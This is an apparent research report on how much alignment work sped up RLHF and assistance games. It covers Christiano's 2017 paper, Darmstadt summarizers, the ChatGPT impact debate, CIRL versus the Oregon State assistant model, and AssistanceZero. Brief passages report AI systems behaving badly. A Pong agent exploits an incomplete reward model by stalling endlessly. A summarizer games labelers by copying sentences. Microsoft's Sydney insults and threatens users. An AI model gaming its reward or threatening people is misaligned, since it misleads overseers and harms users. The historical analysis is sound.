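The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results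 with human feedback come from single runs, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks.

The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

The reduction in human effort mattered more than any single result. The researchers estimated that using a separate reward model cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of about a thousand. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. The team also asked people to compare clips, whereas Akrour's group had asked about whole trajectories. This let the team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

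One experiment showed a problem that later affected language models. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The team fixed this by continuing to ask people about the agent's latest behaviour during training.

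Alignment research clearly supplied the motive. The introduction connects the difficulty of writing rewards to concerns about misalignment, and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other works. Most of the method, however, came from other researchers, who wanted to train robots and other agents without writing rewards by hand.

A reasonable guess is that others would have taken one to three years longer to do preference-based reward learning with deep networks, though the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate. The learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used dated from 2015 and 2016. Other groups had just scaled up related methods, such as inferring a reward from demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues place their own work in that trend. Both facts suggest that a rival was not far behind. However, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano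 (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. That would mean fewer rivals, though he has a stake in the question.

### Human feedback on translation and dialogue

Christiano wanted to move to language almost immediately. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with the language models of the time, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first language project in 2019, using GPT-2. By then several other groups had trained language systems on human judgements.

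Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) applied reward learning to machine translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt with an online shop had failed despite 148,000 star ratings from users. They suspected that those ratings were unreliable, so they recruited university students to rate 800 translations, trained a reward model on the students' ratings, and used its scores to improve a translation system. The system gained more than one point of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

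They also tested whether comparisons are better than ratings. Raters agreed with one another about equally on both tasks, and agreed most on five-point ratings after the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters. Reward models trained on those ratings were also more accurate than ones trained on comparisons. Christiano's team had found the opposite for simulated robots. So another group, starting from translation, might well not have chosen comparisons for RLHF.

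This work grew out of research on learning from partial feedback, where researchers had trained translation systems on simulated judgements since 2016. But it was also connected to alignment research, since Kreutzer and colleagues cite both TAMER and the 2017 paper as examples of learning a reward function from human feedback and then training on it.

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, produces summaries in two phases. It first asks a user to compare summaries and learns a ranking from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for a summary that ranks highly. Earlier methods for learning from partial feedback used each answer only once, so they needed hundreds of thousands of answers. A learned ranking can supply the reinforcement learner with as many rewards as it needs. *Preference-based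 Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) replaced the simple reinforcement learner with a neural one.

Dialogue researchers had also begun to use human judgements. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected conversations between people and chatbots and afterwards extracted several reward functions from them. Their algorithm learned only from this fixed batch of conversations, and they then tested the resulting chatbots on people. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Yi and colleagues also learned rewards from people to improve dialogue models, but converted them into a form that ordinary supervised learning could use.

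Within about two years of the 2017 paper, researchers outside OpenAI had used human judgements to train systems for translation, summarization and conversation, though none of these groups had the complete method that OpenAI later used.

### Five thousand comparisons for style, sixty thousand for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues followed the 2017 method closely, and three of them had worked on it. They showed people four possible texts at a time instead of two clips and extended the Bradley-Terry formula to a choice among four.

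On the style tasks, a model trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the same model without this training 88% of the time when people wanted cheerful text, and 86% when they wanted vivid description. More data didn't help. The team also trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier fitted to product reviews, and people preferred text from the model trained on human judgements 77% of the time. This is good evidence that human judgements were a better training signal than the classifier.

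The summarization models used up to 60,000 comparisons, and their results were harder to interpret:

| Opponent of the 60,000-comparison model | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without this training | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

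The model's summaries beat human-written ones but lost to the source's first three sentences, so it probably hadn't mastered summarization. It had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of its sentences came straight from the source, although it skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 29 of the 30 news cases the researchers checked, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model. But the researchers also suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences because this was quick. The labelers' judgments were also noisy. They chose the same option as the researchers on only 46% of the Reddit posts, where guessing would have given 25%.

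The 2019 paper showed that reinforcement learning could make a large language model satisfy its labelers, but not yet that satisfying them produced good summaries.

### The Darmstadt summarizer and OpenAI's

The best evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI's team is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which Ziegler and colleagues call concurrent. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, mostly from the Darmstadt group, were dissatisfied with ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. They found that it could hardly distinguish good summaries of an article from mediocre ones. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good by human judgement.

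"Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries" (Böhm et al., 2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries that other researchers had published. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human judgement, compared with 0.29 for a common version of ROUGE, and unlike ROUGE it didn't need a human-written summary for comparison. The paper tried training the model to predict the ratings themselves and training it to predict only which of two summaries people had rated higher. The second approach worked better, and it used the same Bradley-Terry loss as Christiano's team had.

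| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles | Up to 60,000 new four-way choices per model |
| Reward model | A small network on top of BERT, a language model that they left unchanged | A fully trained version of GPT-2 |
| Policy | Selects sentences from the article; one version then rephrases them | Writes any text |
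| What prevents gibberish | The narrow choice of outputs | The KL penalty |
| New judgements during training | None | Yes, in the main summarization runs |
| Human test | Five people on 30 articles, and three people on 20 | Three people on each of 1,024 articles |

With the learned reward, the sentence-selecting system scored an average of 2.52 out of 3 with human raters, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. To isolate the effect of the reward, the team also trained one summarizer twice, once with the learned reward and once with ROUGE. The learned-reward version received the higher rating on 75% of articles, and the ROUGE version on 15%. The sample was small, at twenty articles, but the difference was statistically significant.

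In terms of the five levels, the two projects match on the problem and on the reward model's objective, but not on the working system. The Darmstadt policy selected sentences that a journalist had written, so it could hardly produce nonsense, and its designers had no need to keep it near a reference policy. A developer who wanted a general chatbot would have had to solve the problem of nonsensical output separately.

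Without OpenAI's language team, summarizers trained by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human judgements would still have appeared in the same year, so the team hardly sped up that idea. It did more to speed up the training of a large language model to write freely, but we can't tell from these two papers how much. The Darmstadt group left BERT unchanged partly because the group had little data and partly because training BERT would have taken too much computing, so scale was a real obstacle. But the group also proposed applying the idea to translation and dialogue, which suggests that someone would have continued the work.

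The Darmstadt work was concurrent with OpenAI's 2019 project, but it wasn't independent of the 2017 paper. Böhm and colleagues don't cite that paper in 2019, but three of them cite it a year earlier in *APRIL*, as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning. They also cite Kreutzer and colleagues, who cite it too. Someone who read only the 2019 reference list would wrongly conclude that the group didn't know of Christiano's work.

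*APRIL* mentions the 2017 paper in half a sentence, next to Wirth's work on robots, and credits the general approach to Wirth's survey. This citation doesn't show that its method depended on the 2017 paper. The Bradley-Terry loss isn't evidence of influence either, because it was already one of the most widely used tools for learning from comparisons. The Darmstadt researchers could have reached their method from the older literature alone, but they had also read the 2017 paper, so their success can't prove that it was unnecessary.

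### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it set off a rush of investment in AI. Two months later, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against alignment researchers who thought it had sped up dangerous progress.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits, that imitation learning (training a model to reproduce good examples of dialogue) works "nearly as well", and that other people were increasingly certain to adopt RLHF as it became more valuable. He also argues that it was useful to have RLHF early, because researchers can't study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it, and because several more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use the same components.

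A commenter, apparently the "Oliver" whom Christiano mentions in a later footnote, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On this view, RLHF caused most of ChatGPT's success. The commenter added that supporters of RLHF had earlier argued that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, so they could not now excuse it as inevitable.

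Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved greatly since GPT-3. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built for conversation, and it reached a public that hadn't noticed the progress of the previous two years. He thought a model trained only on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons showing "real but modest" differences between them. A user who worked with both on most days found the big improvement came with 002, while another thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue than 002. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI may have trained the models on different data.

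How much impact RLHF had also depends on what the term covers. Text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings, but without a reward model or PPO, and participants in the discussion would disagree about whether that is a form of RLHF. If it is, the model's success is evidence that RLHF was important; otherwise, it is evidence that companies had a good substitute.

Soon afterward, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The commenter argued that this was the result of using the next best method after RLHF, but that relied on another person's guess about how Sydney was trained. Another participant replied that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF and did not repeat themselves as Sydney did, so Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. A third suggested that RLHF makes little difference to a model's good answers but does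 more to prevent bad ones. If so, average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, since a company may refuse to release a product because of its worst answers.

### What ten billion dollars and four weeks measure

The participants offered numbers that are easy to confuse, because they describe different causes and different effects.

| Estimate | Whose | Supposed cause | Supposed effect |
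|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | The commenter | ChatGPT | Extra investment in AI, across all companies |
| At least half | The commenter | RLHF | Its share of ChatGPT's impact |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | The decision to release ChatGPT | Earlier arrival of human-level AI |
| 8 to 16 weeks | The commenter | ChatGPT, including the race between companies | Earlier arrival of human-level AI |
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | Earlier arrival of powerful AI |

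The apparent main disagreement, over the $10 billion figure, was largely a misunderstanding. Christiano first rejected the figure as far too high. The commenter then explained that it referred to total investment in AI, estimating that total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably accept it. He guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year.

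The remaining difference, between one to four weeks and eight to sixteen weeks, comes from assumptions about what the money bought. The commenter thought that it went to more dangerous research than most AI spending does, and that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. None of the estimates is based on a measurement, and Christiano calls his own estimate of a few days a wild guess.

The one-to-four-week figure comes from comparing the real world with one where OpenAI built ChatGPT but didn't release it, so it doesn't measure the effect of RLHF. Measuring that effect requires first estimating how much less successful a chatbot without RLHF would have been, and the participants couldn't settle that question.

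### What the absence of other laboratories proves

The commenter also argued more directly that RLHF was not inevitable. In the year and a half or so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

The constant-rate model of rivals shows how much this can prove. To find the highest rate λ that is still compatible with seeing nobody in $T$ years, at the usual 95% level, set the chance of no arrivals to 5%:

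$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

For a year and a half, the limit is two arrivals per year, so the expected wait is at least six months. This rules out a rival who was only weeks behind, but any wait from seven months to thirty years would fit the evidence.

The commenter's interval is also too short. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the gap was two and a half years. The longer gap strengthens the argument by lowering the highest plausible rate to 1.2 per year and raising the shortest plausible wait to ten months. Even so, two and a half years without a rival would happen 29% of the time if the expected wait were two years and 78% of the time if it were ten, so the observation favours the ten-year wait by less than three to one.

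Counting laboratories has other problems. A company couldn't train a good chatbot with RLHF until it had a good language model, so for some rivals the delay should be measured from well after 2020. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but it hadn't reached the method independently. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language project, had moved there. Leaving out both DeepMind and Anthropic is reasonable when estimating what would have happened without the original work.

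Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models anyway and done something equally good. The commenter objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have done the work if someone had argued against it. Schulman worked at the same company as Christiano, so his case is weak evidence about what rivals would have done. The university groups in Heidelberg and Darmstadt are better evidence, although they were not selling a chatbot.

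Everyone in the industry could read about RLHF by 2020, so the absence of rivals in this period shows that companies were slow to adopt the method, not that it was hard to discover. Most of them probably didn't yet see its commercial value. This fits Christiano's remark that OpenAI was doing RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have done it "when it mattered". It also fits the commenter's view that OpenAI showed everyone else what the method was worth.

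### If the work was inevitable, it earns neither credit nor blame

Another participant recast Christiano's defence as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference and deserves no credit as alignment research. If they wouldn't have, he is responsible for speeding up AI. The participant concluded that the work wasn't beneficial in either case.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if others would eventually have done it, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. He added that if RLHF did speed up AI, this was a downside to weigh against its benefits, not proof that the work was harmful overall.

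This reply refutes the dilemma as stated. Suppose RLHF produces benefits worth 3 units a year and harms worth 2. Bringing it forward by six months then adds 1.5 units of benefit and 1 of harm, for a net gain of 0.5. A shorter speed-up shrinks both numbers in proportion, so the benefit remains larger.

A defender who claims a large benefit and a negligible harm must therefore assume a different speed-up for each, and Christiano's position seems to require this. Researchers could begin to study RLHF in 2017, and companies would have adopted it around 2022 or soon after anyway. If his work gave researchers the method three years earlier and companies only six months earlier, the same numbers would give 9 units of benefit and 1 of harm.

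That version of the defence is coherent, but it needs evidence that researchers used the extra years well. Most of the follow-up work Christiano had hoped for didn't work well with models as weak as GPT-3, and seems to have started working only with later ones. People could therefore have waited, which he calls the most compelling argument against the work's impact. He had expected one line of this research, in which AI systems debate each other or break questions into parts, to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need.

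### Preference training in 2026

Developers still train language models on preferences in 2026, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful or well written. Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside training for reasoning.

Developers often use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons, giving it written instructions for choosing the better reply. Christiano says his group discussed a similar idea early on, in which a model's predictions of human judgement would replace newly collected data.

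Some developers have also dropped the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, combines the Bradley-Terry formula with the KL optimum, $P^*(a)=p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives $r(a)=\beta\log\big(P^*(a)/p(a)\big)+\beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z$, which is hard to compute, cancels:

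$$\Pr(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta\log\dfrac{P(a)}{p(a)}+\beta\log\dfrac{P(b)}{p(b)}\right)}.$$

Developers can fit this expression to people's choices by adjusting the policy $P$ directly, without reinforcement learning. Wilson and colleagues also learned a policy directly from comparisons in 2012, but that similarity is not evidence that this method came from theirs. The whole method follows from the two formulas that RLHF already used.

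## Assistance games: what was older and what was new

Assistance games may have come later than the work they resemble, unlike Taylor's quantilizer, which came first. An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. Alignment researchers at Berkeley proposed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). But a group at Oregon State University had described a similar model of software assistants ten years earlier, so the credit due to the Berkeley paper depends on what it added.

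### A helper that has to infer the goal

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues wanted a general theory of computer assistants. Until then, developers had mostly built each assistant for a specific task, such as filtering email or prompting people with dementia. The model had already appeared in a version dated 2006, and a longer journal version followed in 2014.

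In the model, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, and works towards it. The assistant can observe what the person does but not which goal they picked. It can help or do nothing, and its aim is to make the whole task as cheap as possible for the two of them. The journal version by Fern and colleagues calls this a hidden-goal Markov decision process and defines it as

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G\rangle.$$

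Here $S$ is the set of situations, $G$ is the set of possible goals, and $A$ and $A'$ are the actions available to the person and the assistant. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation, $R$ is the reward, and $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the starting probabilities of situations and goals. $\pi$ is the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation for each goal. This policy is given as part of the problem, like the layout of the kitchen.

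After each action $a$ in situation $s$, the assistant updates its belief about the goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid O_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(g\mid O_{t-1})\,\pi(a\mid s,g),$$

where $O_t$ is everything observed so far and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that someone is equally likely to want wood or gold, and opens a left-hand door 80% of the time when after wood and 20% when after gold. One left-hand door raises the probability of wood from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

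The assistant starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, with better actions exponentially more likely, and then adjusts $\pi$ to the individual it is helping.

Twelve graduate students tried the system in two simple games. In one, they walked through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant opened doors for them. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 55% and 51% compared with the best possible play without help. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. In the other, a kitchen game with eight recipes, the reductions were 64% and 54%.

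Finding the best assistant policy is intractable in general, but Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), proved a guarantee for a restricted case. The assistant offers help with one action at a time, and the person can ignore a bad offer without penalty. If the assistant always makes the offer that suits the most probable group of remaining goals, each rejected offer rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most three bad offers.

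### When asking is better than guessing

An assistant that is unsure of the goal may do better to ask. Suppose two goals are equally likely. A right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.2 but gets a truthful answer. Guessing at once scores 0 on average, while asking and then acting scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

If the assistant already assigns probability $p$ to the likelier goal, a guess is worth

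$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1.$$

This exceeds 0.8 only when $p$ is above 0.9, so the assistant should ask until it is 90% confident. Both the Oregon State model and an assistance game give this result, because the calculation requires only a hidden goal, a reward that depends on it and a person who answers questions.

In 2006, Fern and colleagues gave "asking the agent a question" as an example of an action whose only purpose is to gather information. They suggested that a short look-ahead search could handle such actions, but did not include them in their experiments.

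The main shortcut Fern and colleagues used to choose actions would also have discouraged questions. It scores each action as if the assistant would learn the goal right afterwards. In the example, waiting carries no penalty and scores 1, because the assistant is treated as knowing the goal by its next turn, while asking scores only 0.8. An assistant that relied on this shortcut alone would wait for the person's actions to reveal the goal. That is sensible when ordinary actions soon do so, which Fern and colleagues expected in many settings, but it fails if the person is waiting too.

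The older model implies that an uncertain helper should sometimes ask questions, although its developers never built one that did. The paper that introduced that model, rather than assistance games, deserves credit for the idea.

### A game with two planners

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It identifies two flaws in trying to align a robot by having it learn a person's rewards and then pursue them. First, a robot that adopted the person's rewards as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for the person. Second, the method assumes the person is simply doing the task well, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

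The Oregon State group had made a similar point about the first flaw. A secretary learns the boss's habits in order to help, Fern and colleagues write, and not to take the boss's place. The second flaw led to the new part of the 2016 paper, which defines a CIRL game as

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

$A^H$ and $A^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\Theta$ is a set of reward parameters. The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human observes. $P_0$ is the starting distribution over situations and parameters, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The human's policy is part of the solution, so the list does not include a $\pi$. The aim is to find the pair of policies that together earn the most reward.

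Suppose, in the earlier example, that the person can reveal the goal by acting in a slightly roundabout way, which lowers the reward by 0.05. The pair then gets 0.95, compared with 0.8 if the assistant asks. Solving the CIRL game can produce this hint, because it involves comparing different human policies, and the one with the hint gets a higher reward. The Oregon State model can't derive it. If $\pi$ happens to include the hint, the assistant will understand it and the pair will get the same 0.95, but the model doesn't explain why a person would give it.

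In the 2016 paper's own example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

A human with $\theta=0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the next.

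Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The two totals are equal at $\theta=41/92$, and by symmetry one of each stops being best above 51/92. A human who plans therefore makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while one who ignores the robot does so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects them.

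They also tested the idea on a simulated robot that learned from demonstrations where the rewards were on a grid. In one illustrated case, an expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while a teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure. A program played the human, so the experiment shows that teaching would help this robot, but not that people would teach it this way.

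### Agreeing on what a hint means

The pair earns 0.95 only if the person and the machine interpret the hint the same way. If a detour to the left could stand for either goal, there are two equally good conventions. When the person follows one and the machine the other, the machine guesses wrong and the pair earns −1.05. If each picks at random, the average is −0.05, much worse than asking.

Let $c$ be the chance that the conventions match. Hinting is then worth $0.95c-1.05(1-c)=2c-1.05$, which beats asking only if $c$ exceeds 92.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and leave the problem of reaching agreement to later work.

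The Oregon State model avoids the problem by treating $\pi$ as a fact to learn. In an assistance game, the robot can't interpret an action in isolation, because the action's meaning depends on what the person would have done with a different goal. The robot's belief update therefore depends on the entire human policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

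Solving such games also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$ can find the best pair by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. At each step the coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. With four actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such rules.

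Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this exponential growth in computation because the human already has all the information. Their method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. They could then solve larger games, in which the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

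### How the Berkeley paper cites the Oregon State model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the older hidden-goal model in the Berkeley paper's section on related research and call it a special case of CIRL. They say that a robot helps a human in both frameworks, but that the key difference is that Fern's group treats the human as part of the environment, which leaves out the human's incentive to teach the robot.

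This is a fair description, although "special case" needs qualifying because each model is more general than the other in some respect. The older model lets the effects of an action depend on the hidden goal, which the CIRL definition doesn't allow. It also accepts any human policy, however poor, while the optimal pair of policies in a CIRL game assumes a human who plans perfectly.

| | Oregon State model, 2006–2014 | CIRL, 2016 |
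|---|---|---|
| What the machine doesn't know | Which of a finite set of goals the person has | Reward parameters, which may vary continuously |
| The person's policy | Given, and possibly far from optimal | Chosen together with the machine's |
| Questions | Possible in the model, absent from the experiments | Possible in the model, absent from the experiments |
| Teaching | Only if the given policy includes it | Follows from the solution |
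| Tests | Twelve people, plus simulations | Simulations |

The reference list contains only the 2014 journal version, so a reader relying on it would date the older model to two years before CIRL instead of ten. The citation doesn't show that the Berkeley group started from the older model, and the paper presents its idea as a repair of inverse reinforcement learning, a field that co-author Stuart Russell had helped to found. Most likely, two lines of research, one on software assistants and one on learning rewards from behaviour, arrived at overlapping models.

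Fern and colleagues at Oregon State also noted in 2007 that their model assumed a person "oblivious" to the assistant, and wrote that it would be interesting to relax this assumption without making the problem intractable. They mentioned interactive POMDPs, a more general framework from 2004 in which each agent models the other's beliefs, and described their own as simpler.

The assumption was therefore in print for nine years before the Berkeley paper removed it. If nobody else did so in that time, the constant-rate model of rivals puts the highest plausible rate at about one every three years (3/9), so the expected wait without that paper would have been at least three years. But this estimate assumes a constant rate, and the rate in 2016 may have been well above the average for the previous nine years. Much of the material was available by 2013, because robotics researchers had studied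 motions that reveal a robot's intention, and others had studied how to choose good examples for teaching a reward function. After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, more people also had a reason to reexamine the assumption.

### AssistanceZero and its fixed human model

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning, the approach behind RLHF. An assistant that learns and acts within a single policy can start with work that every likely goal requires and put off a question until the answer matters.

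Shah's group also showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a POMDP with one decision-maker. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this an "assistance POMDP" in *AssistanceZero*. Fixing the human's policy thus turns the newer model back into nearly the same one that Fern's group called an "assistant POMDP" in 2006.

The *AssistanceZero* paper, whose authors include Russell and Anca Dragan from the 2016 paper, is the most ambitious test of assistance games described so far in this report. An assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each block can be one of ten types. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an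 incorrect one loses 1.

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. They extended AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, so that the network also predicts rewards and the human's next actions. The table shows results from 1,000 test games, in which the assistants helped a program that imitates a human player build houses the assistants had not seen in training.

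| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human model placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most additions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant saved the human model about a fifth of its work, while more of the house got built. In a separate study, real players took significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by a process like the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

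These results are good evidence for a helper that stays uncertain about the goal, but they provide less evidence about the part of the theory that was new in 2016. The assistant learned a best response to a fixed human model. A model fitted to real players may include hints that they happened to give, but the training doesn't determine which hints would be worth giving. Laidlaw's group used far better algorithms to scale up the kind of problem that Fern's group had posed.

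Laidlaw and colleagues also assume that the human's action depends only on the current situation and the goal, and cite the 2016 paper for a proof that some optimal human policy has this form. In that paper's result, the action can also depend on the robot's current belief. The difference matters when a hint takes several steps. Suppose a person has to convey one of four goals by pressing a two-button switch twice, and the presses leave no trace. The person must be able to choose the second press differently from the first. A rule based only on the goal and the situation can't do that reliably, because the situation is the same at both presses.

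Laidlaw and colleagues generously credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games, under different names. This relabels the older work, since Fern's group described one decision-maker and never called it a game, but here the relabeling gives credit to people outside alignment research.

### Language models that learn to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards individual replies that people rate highly. In the asking example, if a rater judges only the first reply, a question scores −0.2 and a guess scores 0 on average, so training favours guessing. If the rater judges the whole conversation, the question scores 0.8.

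A developer can therefore get a model to ask questions without any theory of assistance, by counting later rewards as reinforcement learning ordinarily does. In 2002 a team that included Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns had already used reinforcement learning to choose the responses of NJFun, a spoken system that answered questions about local attractions. Fern and colleagues discuss NJFun and note that their own model could describe it.

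Two projects from 2025 apply this reasoning to language models. CollabLLM, from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which it estimates by simulating the user's later turns. SWEET-RL, from researchers at Meta and Berkeley, trains a model to write programs and design web pages with a simulated partner. Only the partner can see the target, so the model has to find out what the partner wants.

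Both share their problem and much of their objective with assistance games, since the goal is hidden and the system is rewarded for serving it. They are closer to the Oregon State model than to CIRL, because the simulated user follows a fixed policy and doesn't learn to teach. Their objectives don't show that they descended from either, since the same training could have come from dialogue research or from the ordinary practice of rewarding a whole task.

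Shared methods can mislead in the same way. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from their words and actions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the possible goals. Fern's group used the same shortcut, called Q-MDP, but credited it to Anthony Cassandra's 1998 thesis on POMDPs, so anyone who had studied POMDPs could have learned it without hearing of the group's assistant.

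A paper on collaborative language models may have drawn on assistance games without citing them, just as Taylor may have influenced OpenAI without appearing in its reference list.

The training objective can still narrow down which part of the earlier work is in dispute. Training a language model against fixed simulated users requires nothing that was new in 2016, even if the developers had read the Berkeley paper closely. The case for crediting that paper would be stronger if the developers also trained the simulated users to reveal their goals in ways the model could learn to interpret.

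## Iterated amplification and expert iteration: two routes to one training loop

Expert iteration and iterated amplification both train a model to quickly give answers that it could previously reach only with much more work. Researchers working on game-playing programs published expert iteration in 2017. Paul Christiano had been developing iterated amplification as a proposal for aligning AI since at least 2014. Some of the key documents are only months apart, so we can't tell from the order of publication who could have learned from whom.

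### A network that learns from its own search

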